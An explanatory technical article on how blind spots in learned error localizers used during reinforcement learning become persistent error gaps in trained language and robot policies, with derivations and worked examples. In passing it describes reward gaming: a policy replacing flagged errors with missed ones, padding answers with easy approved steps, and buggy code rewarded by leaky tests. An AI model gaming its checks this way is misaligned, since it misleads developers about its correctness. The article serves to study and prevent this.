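# How errors in learned error-finders become gaps in the models they help train

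## How a learned model comes to choose where corrections land

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on its own outputs using reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure grades it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest score is an *outcome reward*, a single number for the whole output, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

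An outcome reward doesn't indicate which part of an output went wrong. To make corrections more precise, a developer can add a second learned model, a *localizer*, which marks the parts of an output that are wrong or that matter most. Training then corrects the policy at the marked places, so it rarely corrects errors that the localizer rarely marks.

### The pipeline, from output to evaluation

A robotics experiment illustrates every stage. In *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to control a simulated robot from camera images and a written instruction. Each policy acts in short chunks. In one failed run, the robot loses hold of a hammer and then tries to recover it. A penalty on the whole run would punish the recovery attempts along with the drop.

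The policy attempts the task, and the simulator records success or failure. The localizer, a vision-language model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,024 annotated failures, then processes the video of each failed run and outputs the interval in which the last unrecovered error began. That interval determines a *mask*, a set of weights (one per token, step or pixel) that scale the training signal. Suppose a run has four chunks, numbered from 0, and the localizer places the start of the error in chunk 1 or 2. The mask is then 1, 1, 1, 0, so the penalty applies to every chunk up to the end of the interval but not to chunk 3. The algorithm multiplies the penalty by the mask and updates the policy's parameters.

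During evaluation, the finished policy acts without the localizer. Its average success rate over seven tasks was 68.6%, compared with 65.0% when the penalty covered the whole failed run. On test failures, the localizer identified the exact end of the annotated interval 68.1% of the time and came within one chunk 91.8% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also tried random cut-off points on two of the tasks, which helps show how much of the gain came from finding the errors. In the hammer task, random cuts gave 71.9% success, worse than no cut (74.2%) and much worse than the localizer's cuts (81.3%). In an object-handover task, random cuts gave 41.4% and the localizer's gave 43.8%, both well above the 34.8% of the full penalty. The localizer's lead over random cuts there was only six episodes out of 256, so most of the benefit in that task seems to have come from penalizing less, wherever the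 cut fell.

Some pipelines use the localizer's marks to choose what the policy rewrites. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the localizer flags a doubtful claim in a long factual answer, and the policy then decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Training updates the policy's weights using a reward for that response. The mask here applies to claims, and an unflagged claim has weight zero in the mask because the policy isn't prompted to revisit it.

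### The masked update

For a prompt $x$ and an output with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the change in the policy's weights $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is the form that Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, uses. It reads most easily from the right. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the policy gave to the token it actually wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the weights so that this token becomes more likely. The *advantage* $A$ measures how much better the output scored than a baseline. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, describe it as a multiplier: a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone. The mask weight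 $m_t$ turns that push up, down or off at token $t$.

Because the factors multiply, a mask weight of zero cancels the direct correction at that token, however bad the output was. Updates at other tokens can still shift its probability, because all tokens share the same model parameters. Working implementations also limit how far a single update can move a token's probability, but a mask weight of zero still has the same effect.

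Masks differ in whether they keep the total training weight fixed. Zhao and colleagues leave the remaining weights unchanged, so a masked run counts for less. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the average weight at one, so only the placement of the credit changes. Weight removed from one token is then added to others, so a localizer that misses an error also increases the weight on the tokens it flagged.

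### Why one advantage per output is coarse

The usual point of comparison is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that has no localizer. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Every token of output $i$ receives this same number, as though the mask were 1 everywhere. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this follows from having only a final reward and a group-mean baseline. If all the outputs in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

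In a small example problem, a buyer pays for four notebooks at 3 dollars each with a 20-dollar note, and the task is to find the change due. Three of four attempts are correct, and the incorrect one runs as follows.

> Step 1: The notebooks cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
> Step 2: The change is 20 − 12 = 9 dollars.
> Step 3: The answer is 9.

The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each right output has an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. GRPO applies −1.73 to every token of the wrong solution, including the correct multiplication in step 1. A mask of 0, 1, 1 would remove the penalty from step 1. Whether to penalize step 3 is a design choice, since it follows correctly from the wrong result in step 2.

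Partly correct failures like this one are common. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong solutions from a training run and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. These figures come from a localizer. In a sample checked against a stronger model, it placed the first error too early more often than too late, so the true share is probably higher.

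Liu and colleagues also restarted the policy from such correct openings on 30 competition problems. At least one restart reached the right answer on eight problems where all 32 ordinary attempts had failed. But each opening got 32 continuations, so the restarts had many more tries in total, which may explain some of the gain.

GRPO's uniform credit is less harmful than it looks in the notebook example. If the three right solutions open with the same step 1 as the wrong one, that step receives +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, and the pushes cancel. Only the subtraction, where the solutions differ, receives a net push. A sound step is penalized when the wrong solution took a route that none of the right ones shared, because nothing then offsets the penalty. This makes GRPO's signal noisy, but much of the noise averages out over many samples.

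A mask can remove noise, but it can also shift the average. Zhao and colleagues work out the exchange rate. Let $d$ be the shift in the average update that the mask causes, $\Delta_V$ the variance it removes, and $n$ the number of groups in a batch. The masked update lies closer, in mean squared error, to the average that full GRPO aims at only if

$$\|d\|^2 < \frac{\Delta_V}{n}$$

The benefit on the right shrinks as the batch grows, and the shift on the left stays where it is. More data will therefore not wash out a localizer's consistent mistakes. (GRPO's average is a reference point here and no ideal, since its own normalization distorts it somewhat.)

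A training method can assign finer credit without a separate localizer. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares the intermediate answers in a chain of reasoning with the answer key, and rewards or penalizes each segment according to the answer it leads to. Zhai and colleagues have the policy reread its own output with and without the information that a checker used, and they weight the tokens whose predictions change. Both methods need a reference or a checkable requirement. Localizers are most attractive where these are scarce or can be used to check only the final answer.

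### Four kinds of localizer

A *critic* is a language model that writes a critique naming the errors in an output. For instance, *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model to list the wrong steps of a solution, then lowers the reward on those steps' tokens. In reinforcement learning, "critic" also has an older meaning, a model that predicts future reward, which is called a *value function* here.

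Step verifiers, usually called *process reward models* (PRMs), score each step of a piece of reasoning. Using these scores to mark errors requires a threshold. Liu and colleagues treat the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an output. Prasad and colleagues use two probes in sequence. The first finds the stretches of text that make a factual claim, and the second estimates the probability that each claim is false.

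Saliency maps, called heat maps when they cover an image, give each token or pixel a number for how strongly it affects some model's score. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives similar token weights from the gradients of a frozen reward model. A high number does not necessarily mean that a token or pixel is wrong, because correct parts can also strongly affect the score.

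### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose the localizer flags nothing in the notebook solution. This is a *miss*, a real error without a flag. If the pipeline penalizes only flagged steps, "20 − 12 = 9" receives no correction. Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues instead keep the ordinary penalty on all parts of a failed output that has no usable flag, so a complete miss only makes the correction less precise.

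A *false alarm* is a flag on a correct part. If the localizer flags step 1 as well as step 2, the update pushes the policy away from a correct multiplication.

The localizer may also detect an error but flag the wrong step, say step 3. Counted step by step, this is both a miss and a false alarm. It needs its own name because many pipelines act on everything before or after the flag, so it matters whether the flag is early or late. On 1,700 annotated solutions with wrong final answers, the verifier that Liu and colleagues used placed the first error correctly in 63.2% of cases, too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%; in the other 4.5% it found none. Their method rewards the steps before the flag, so an early flag only withholds reward from some sound steps, while a late flag rewards a wrong one. They chose their threshold with this in mind. In the robot pipeline, an early flag is worse than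 a late one. The penalty stops at the flag, so an early flag can leave the real error unpenalized, while a late one only penalizes some recovery attempts, as GRPO would have done anyway.

In the last kind of failure, the correction lands in the right place but pushes in the wrong direction. The sign of the advantage comes from the output as a whole, and a mask of non-negative weights cannot change it. If a second slip in a solution happens to undo the first, the final answer is right and the advantage is positive, so a localizer that correctly concentrates the mask on the flawed steps will make them more likely. To guard against this, Gandhi and colleagues give the weight in above-average outputs to the steps that a judge model approved, and in below-average outputs to the steps it faulted. This depends on the judge being right, and the typical step in their data got its weight from a single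 verdict. Hu and colleagues find a related problem at the token level, where the update from a shared advantage does not always point toward higher reward. When the policy rewrites text, the equivalent failure is replacing one false claim with another.

### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

People who build detectors use "positive" to mean a flag, while people who build verifiers use it to mean an acceptance. Xie and colleagues use the detector sense when they discuss ways to avoid false positives, meaning sound steps that the critic marks as wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses the verifier sense, in which a false positive is a wrong response that the verifier rewards and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) explains that the first mistake rewards the policy for being wrong, while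 the second penalizes it for behavior that deserved a reward.

| What happens | Name used here | Detector usage | Verifier usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong part goes unflagged | Miss | False negative | False positive |
| A sound part gets a flag | False alarm | False positive | False negative |

The reversal also applies to precision and recall. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. Recall here is the share of *correct* answers that the checker accepts, so it doesn't measure the share of errors that the checker catches. What counts as a mistake also depends on the designer's aim. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters.

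From here on, "miss" and "false alarm" replace both pairs of terms, even where a source uses one of those pairs. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the localizer flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that fall on real errors.

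## How a localizer's misses become gaps in the trained model

If the localizer misses "20 − 12 = 9" in the notebook solution, that one miss has little effect on the trained model. The policy will make similar slips in other outputs, and a flag on any of those helps train away the same habit. Misses matter more when the localizer overlooks the same kind of error nearly every time. That kind of error is a *blind spot*, and if it persists or becomes more common in the trained model because the localizer didn't flag it, it is a *learned gap*.

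### What a wrong mask adds to the update

Suppose an ideal mask $m^*_t$ gives weight 1 to the wrong parts of an output and 0 to the sound ones, and write $g_t$ for the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability. The average masked update then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t m_t A\, g_t\Big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t m^*_t A\, g_t\Big]}_{U^*} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (m_t - m^*_t)\, A\, g_t\Big]$$

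The first term, $U^*$, is the update that a perfect localizer would produce. The second holds everything that the localizer's mistakes contribute.

If a localizer raises no false alarms and flags every real error with the same probability $r$, regardless of the error's content, its mask is on average $r$ times the ideal one, so the average update is $r\,U^*$. The misses shorten the update but don't change its direction, and a higher learning rate would roughly restore its length.

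Now let recall differ between kinds of error. Let $r_k$ be the recall on kind $k$, $\bar r$ the overall recall, and $U^*_k$ the part of the ideal update that comes from errors of kind $k$. The average update becomes

$$\bar r\, U^* + \sum_k (r_k - \bar r)\, U^*_k$$

The sum on the right gives the kinds of error that the localizer finds easily more than their share of the correction, and the kinds it tends to miss less than theirs. A higher learning rate scales this imbalance along with the rest of the correction, and larger batches do not remove it.

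Gupta and Joshi call a checker's mistake *random* if it depends on nothing about the prompt or the output except whether the output is correct. They call it *systematic* if it depends on some other property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. They take the distinction from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which injects both kinds of mistake into training.

A localizer's systematic mistakes can depend on an error's position rather than its subject matter. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (Li, Hong and Lan, 2026) found this with a signal that compares the policy's token predictions with and without the correct answer in view. On competition problems whose answer is a bare number, seeing the answer shifted the predictions by only 0.039 nats per token on average (a nat is a unit of information), compared with 0.90 on a benchmark where the model saw a full worked solution.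 The small signal on the competition problems rose toward the end, near the final answer, so token weights built from it would put little weight on a mistake in the middle of the reasoning. A stronger model would not help much, because a three-digit answer carries at most about 6.9 nats, spread here over some 500 tokens.

### Recall minus false-alarm rate

False alarms enter through the *false-alarm rate* $f$, the share of sound parts that the localizer flags. (This is not one minus precision, which is a share of the flags.) Suppose first that the flag itself is the reward, so that an output earns 1 if unflagged and 0 if flagged. A right output earns $1 - f$ on average and a wrong one $1 - r$. The difference is

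$$J = (1 - f) - (1 - r) = r - f$$

Only this difference, $J$, drives learning, because the group baseline subtracts the reward that right and wrong outputs have in common. Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index and use it to evaluate diagnostic tests. It equals one minus the sum of the two error rates, so it stays the same when the names of those rates are swapped between detector and verifier terminology.

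Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the course of training. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the reward, by which GRPO divides. With one right and one wrong way to answer,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

One factor $p(1-p)$ comes from averaging the gradient over sampled outputs, and the other from converting a change in the policy's internal scores into a change in probability. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become more or less likely. When $J$ is positive, their probability falls toward zero, more slowly the smaller $J$ is. When $J$ is zero, their probability doesn't change on average, and when $J$ is negative, it rises toward one.

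In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They ran each setting five times, training for 1,410 steps each time.

| $J$ | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
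| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The order matches the prediction, and the fall below zero is drastic. $J$ does not fully determine the result, since misses do more harm than false alarms in the two rows at 0.3. Dividing by $\sigma(p)$ partly explains this. For a prompt that the policy fails 87% of the time, a checker that rejects most right answers and all wrong ones rarely gives a reward. Its reward therefore has a small standard deviation, and the equation gives it a push about 2.3 times as strong as that of the checker that accepts most wrong answers. Late in training, the equation gives the stronger push to the checker without false alarms, but these runs ended long before then.

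Rad and colleagues sum up the regime above zero as "rate, not fate": noise changes how fast the policy improves and leaves its destination alone. The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- One binary reward covers the whole output.
- The flips are independent of everything except true correctness.
- Steps are small, and each uses fresh outputs from the current policy.
- The policy already produces some right answers.
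- No penalty ties the policy to its starting model.
- All wrong answers face the same chance of a flag.

Many pipelines break the fifth assumption by adding a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with this penalty, random noise leads to a strictly worse end point, though still a better one than the reference model. Noise weakens the reward's push away from the reference model, so the push and the penalty balance closer to that model. Rad and colleagues find the same balance point when they add the penalty to their equation. If a localizer has a blind spot, extra training may therefore never close the gap, because the kind of error it flags weakly settles at a higher level than the others and stays there.

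A mask breaks the first assumption, with milder consequences. If a localizer flags real errors at rate $r$ and sound parts at rate $f$, both at random, its average mask is $f + J m^*_t$. The average update is then $J\,U^*$ plus $f$ times the ordinary unmasked update. At $J = 0$ the flags carry no information about where the errors are, and the average update is plain GRPO scaled by $f$. The policy still learns, because a correct outcome reward still separates good outputs from bad ones. A useless localizer is therefore much more dangerous as the source of the reward than as a mask on a reward that comes from elsewhere.

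When a localizer has blind spots, its recall differs by type of error, so each type has its own $J$ (recall minus the false-positive rate). Suppose it flags 35% of right outputs, 90% of outputs with type A errors and 30% of those with type B errors. With six A errors for every four B errors, overall recall is 0.66 and $J$ is 0.31, which looks healthy. But if an output earns a reward of 1 when it isn't flagged and 0 when it is, outputs with B errors earn 0.70 on average and right outputs only 0.65. At first, training makes both more common as A errors decline, so accuracy rises. Once A errors are rare, B errors replace right outputs and accuracy falls.

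An uneven checker does not always do visible damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines code policies trained against weak unit tests, a case where $J$ is well above zero. The tests gave seemingly undeserved rewards to 8.82% of outputs, and nearly half of those outputs were wrong code, concentrated on tasks predictable from the tests alone. Performance on held-out problems still stayed within the study's preregistered margin. The weak tests were therefore harmless on average, even though training kept rewarding buggy code on a cluster of tasks.

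### Two kinds of error over five rounds

A small calculation shows how a blind spot builds up even when no kind of error has a negative $J$. A policy makes 1,000 errors on a fixed set of prompts, 600 of type A and 400 of type B. The localizer has a recall of 0.9 on A and 0.3 on B and raises no false alarms. Each round of training removes half of the flagged errors of each type, so A shrinks by 45% per round and B by 15%. For comparison, the last column shows the results for a localizer with the same overall recall of 0.66 whose misses are random.

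| Round | A errors | B errors | Total | Flagged | Overall recall | B's share | Total if misses are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 660 | 0.66 | 40% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 330 | 340 | 670 | 399 | 0.60 | 51% | 670 |
| 3 | 100 | 246 | 345 | 164 | 0.47 | 71% | 301 |
| 5 | 30 | 178 | 208 | 80 | 0.39 | 85% | 135 |

After five rounds, true errors have fallen by 79%, but flagged errors have fallen by 88%. A developer who tracks progress by counting flags therefore overestimates the improvement. Only checking the unflagged parts would reveal the difference.

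The localizer has not changed, and its recall on each error type is the same as at the start. Its overall recall drops to 0.39 only because the easy errors are gone. A recall figure measured on the untrained policy's outputs therefore becomes outdated as soon as training works.

After one round, the two localizers are tied at 670. They differ only from the second round on, when a larger share of the remaining errors are of the kinds the uneven localizer tends to miss. Whatever the numbers, if each round removes a fixed fraction of the errors a localizer flags, then among localizers with equal overall recall at the start, the one with equal recall on every kind of error leaves the fewest errors from round two onward. A short pilot run can therefore make a localizer with a blind spot look as good as one without.

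B still shrank, from 400 to 178. With any recall above zero, the gap in this example is temporary, and B takes 16 rounds to reach the level that A reached in five. The gap becomes permanent if recall on B is zero, if a KL penalty halts the decline, or if the developer stops at round five because almost no flags remain.

### When correcting one kind of error affects another

The calculation assumes that corrections to A do not affect B. This is unlikely to hold exactly in a neural network, because all outputs share the same parameters. Correcting A could make B better or worse.

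Both types of error may stem from one weakness, so a policy that learns to recheck its subtraction may also start catching misread quantities. If B shrinks each round by its own 15% plus one third of the rate at which A shrinks, it ends at about 67 errors instead of 178. If the fraction is two thirds, B shrinks as fast as A and the blind spot no longer matters. This transfer between error types is the most direct way for an imperfect localizer to do no harm, and it doesn't require the localizer to improve.

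The opposite influence arises because probabilities sum to one, so making one continuation less likely must make others more likely. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains only on outputs that a checker has rejected, states the difficulty as "negatives specify what to avoid, not where probability mass should move." In the standard softmax form of a policy, where each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of a score, a penalty on one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likeliest alternatives gain most. Penalizing "9" after "20 − 12 =" will mostly raise the probability of "8" if that is already the likeliest alternative. Otherwise, it will mostly raise the probability of another wrong digit.

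In the example, if a fifth of the A errors that training removes turn into B errors, B errors end at about 248. If the share is above roughly 22%, B errors increase in the first round, because more are added than the 60 that the localizer's flags remove. Rewarding right outputs counteracts this, because the probability taken from A errors can then move to right outputs instead of B errors. Ordinary GRPO rewards right outputs whenever a group contains a success, but a pipeline that only penalizes flagged parts does not reward them at all.

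In Rad and colleagues' model, a checker that treats all wrong answers alike evens out their frequencies over time, because the common ones decline faster than the rare ones. If errors become concentrated in one kind during training, that suggests something is treating the kinds differently. Unequal recall is one possible cause, but some errors may also be harder to unlearn.

### The residual in SAEPO

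Many localizers assign graded scores rather than all-or-nothing flags, so they need a finer account of which mistakes matter. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, a different paper from the robot study) scores tokens with a sparse autoencoder. This is a model that breaks a language model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A token scores high if its features resemble those in right answers to the same question more than those in wrong ones. The method normalizes the score, multiplies it by a strength $\alpha$, and adds the result to the token's advantage.

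The standard of comparison is $P(s)$, the probability that the policy reaches a right answer if it continues from the prefix $s$. Under the ideal credit that Li and colleagues define, a token deserves to become more likely exactly when it raises this probability. The SAEPO analysis writes the expected score at a prefix as

$$f(s) = c\,P(s) + b + e(s)$$

where $c > 0$ and $b$ are constants for each question, and $e(s)$ is whatever the success probability fails to explain. (Here $f$ is a score and no longer the false-alarm rate.) The paper's Proposition 3 states that the score's average contribution to the update is $\alpha(G + R)$. The first part, $G$, is the gradient of the success rate, with questions weighted by $c$. The second is a residual due to the score's errors:

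$$R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(e(s_t) - \bar e(s_{t-1})\big)\, g_t\Big]$$

with $\bar e(s_{t-1})$ the average of $e$ over the tokens that could have come next. If $R$ is shorter than $G$, a small enough step along the score's contribution raises the weighted success rate, even if the score is wrong in many places. A longer residual removes that guarantee.

The proposition also bounds $R$ by the maximum output length times the largest gradient times the largest deviation of $e$ from its local average. For outputs of thousands of tokens, this bound is far too loose to be reassuring. The paper does not claim that the deviations are small everywhere, but it does report experiments. When a second model introduced a single error into a correct step, the score of the edited tokens fell by 0.58 standard deviations on average. When the second model repaired a wrong step, the score rose by only 0.16.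 The score moves in the right direction on average, but these results don't show how it behaves on any particular kind of error.

A cruder experiment reversed the sign of the score. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 35.6% with plain GRPO, 38.7% with the score and 25.5% with the reversed score. Accuracy fell from 21.5% to 7.6% on olympiad problems but stayed at about 75% on grade-school word problems, so a badly misleading localizer can evidently leave accuracy on an easy benchmark unchanged.

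$R$ depends only on differences between alternative next tokens at the same prefix, so if the score is off by the same amount for every possible continuation of a prefix, the error cancels. A mask, however, multiplies the advantage, so a mask that is too low for every continuation of a prefix weakens learning at that point.

### Errors that cannot change the optimum

*Potential-based reward shaping* builds this cancellation into the reward. A *potential* $\Phi(s)$ is any estimate of how promising a state is, and in text generation the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. At each step the policy earns, on top of the outcome reward, the change in potential

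$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, often 1 for language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding $F$ keeps the optimal policy the same for an arbitrary potential. Accuracy does not come into it. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, tasks of finite length need one further condition: the potential must be zero at every final state.

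This happens because the sum telescopes. With $\gamma = 1$, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, and that is the same for every answer to the prompt. For example, in the wrong notebook solution, suppose a step scorer rates the bare prompt at 0.5 and the state after step 1 at 0.9. A good scorer lowers its rating to 0.1 after the faulty subtraction, while a scorer that misses the error keeps it at 0.9. The last two rows show a penalty of 1 per flagged step.

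| Extra reward | Step 1 | Step 2 (wrong) | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping, good scorer | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Shaping, error missed | +0.4 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Penalty, error flagged | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Penalty, error missed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The miss only delays the negative feedback under shaping, but it changes the total reward under the penalty, so there the policy can gain by replacing an error that the localizer flags with one that it misses.

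The invariance depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. If it credits each token with all the reward that follows, shaping adds $-\Phi(s_{t-1})$ to that credit. This term is fixed before the policy picks the token, so it cancels on average, just as a shared error does in SAEPO. A pipeline that credits each step only with its own $F$ loses the invariance. In the second row of the table, it would penalize the step after the faulty subtraction instead of the subtraction itself.

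Per-step penalties and bonuses do not telescope. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which outputs score best, and that repeated bonuses can favor longer ones. Course slides from Brown University (2024) explain that in tasks where states recur, the extra rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero, or the learner will circle to collect them. A growing text never returns to an earlier prefix, but a policy rewarded for each approved step can pad its answer with easy ones. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make the best policy suboptimal without further assumptions about the task.

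A mask does not have the potential form either. Replacing $A$ by $m_t A$ adds $(m_t - 1)A$, which depends on the token the policy chose and on the output's outcome, so it is not guaranteed to cancel. Still, a mask on a correct outcome reward is safer than a penalty in one respect. It gives no reward for a missed error, and a policy that always succeeds has zero advantage everywhere, so training does not push it away from success. But training can still stall early, at a policy whose remaining errors the localizer rarely flags, unless successful outputs in the same groups keep improving the policy.

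Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training, as it would if a developer retrained the step scorer. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* relies on a proof that the guarantee survives such changes, whereas *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a frozen potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes. The two positions seem reconcilable. The sum telescopes only if each state has the same value on arrival and on departure, so changing the scorer between batches is harmless as long as one version scores each output from start to finish.

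Potential-based shaping prevents the localizer's errors from changing which policy is optimal, but it also prevents the localizer from improving on that policy. If the answer checker accepts right answers reached by invalid steps, the best policy under that checker may reason badly, and potential-based shaping cannot fix that. Developers who add a localizer for this reason need a reward that changes the optimal policy, and the errors the localizer misses then help determine what that policy is.

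## Testing whether a localizer finds the real errors

A localizer doesn't flag the errors in its blind spots, so its output alone can't reveal them. To find blind spots before training, a developer has to run the localizer on outputs whose errors have known locations and count the errors it misses. People or stronger models can mark the errors, or the developer can insert some on purpose. The developer knows exactly where the inserted errors are, but they may be easier to find than the ones a policy makes by itself.

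A saliency map is *faithful* if it highlights the parts of an input that the model used, and *accurate* if it highlights the parts that are wrong. Suppose a reward model gives the wrong notebook solution a low score only because the solution is short. A faithful map of that score need not highlight "20 − 12 = 9". Conversely, an edge detector can trace a crack in a photo of a pipe even though its output doesn't depend on the model. Training needs accurate maps, but a saliency method gets all its information about errors from the model, so if its maps don't depend on the model, any accuracy is a coincidence that may not carry over to other outputs.

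### Gradient-based maps

Let $S(x)$ be the score that a model gives to an input $x$, such as an image classifier's score for "bird". The simplest map is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how quickly the score changes with a small change to each pixel. For a linear model $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the map is $(w_1, w_2)$. Text tokens can't change slightly, so developers take the gradient with respect to the vector of numbers that represents each token.

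Gradients overlook features whose effect has leveled off. If $S = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, even though the feature accounts for the whole score. *Integrated gradients* starts from a baseline $b$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the input. With $z_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha x$ as the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, feature $i$ gets its average gradient over the path times its total change:

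$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\, \int_0^1 \nabla_i S(z_\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the example gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full change in the score.

Several other methods modify the gradient. *SmoothGrad* averages the maps from many noisy copies of the input. *Guided backpropagation* sets negative gradients to zero as it works backward through the network. *Grad-CAM*, a kind of class activation map, takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer and so gives a coarser map.

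### Early tests of saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that explains what a model learned should change in both tests.

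When the model's weights were randomized, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation barely did. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the image stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but the signs became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. A mask made from absolute values could therefore look reasonable even if it came from a largely random network.

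Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends partly on the test images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the checks on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing is also weak evidence that a method finds the right pixels, because a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong ones.

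Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the highlighted pixels carry the information a classifier needs. Deleting those pixels and measuring the drop in accuracy is an unreliable test, because images with large parts missing are unlike the training images, which lowers accuracy wherever the deletions are. Deleting a random 90% of the input cut accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photos, from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images with the same kind of deletions still reached 63.53%.

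Hooker and colleagues deleted the top-ranked pixels from the training images as well as the test images, and retrained five networks for each method and each level of deletion. A better importance map should make the retrained accuracy fall further. Accuracy fell less with gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation than with random deletion, on all three datasets and at every level. Averaging noisy maps with SmoothGrad didn't help. Squaring the maps before averaging, or taking their variance, did far better than random deletion.

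Remove-and-retrain has its own weaknesses. The map comes from the original network, but the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects while the others spread their deletions across the image, so that bias may explain some of their lead.

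Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing a localizer in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, because they planted the signal to be found. They trained image classifiers on data in which a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background appeared in only one class. They kept the classifiers that relied on this signal, defined as those that switched their prediction to that class more than 85% of the time when the signal was added to other images. They then compared each explanation map with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. On their similarity scale, unrelated images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 counts as high.

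The results for the tag also include classifiers that ignored it:

| Method | Bone age, tag used | Bone age, tag ignored | Dog breeds, tag used | Dog breeds, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
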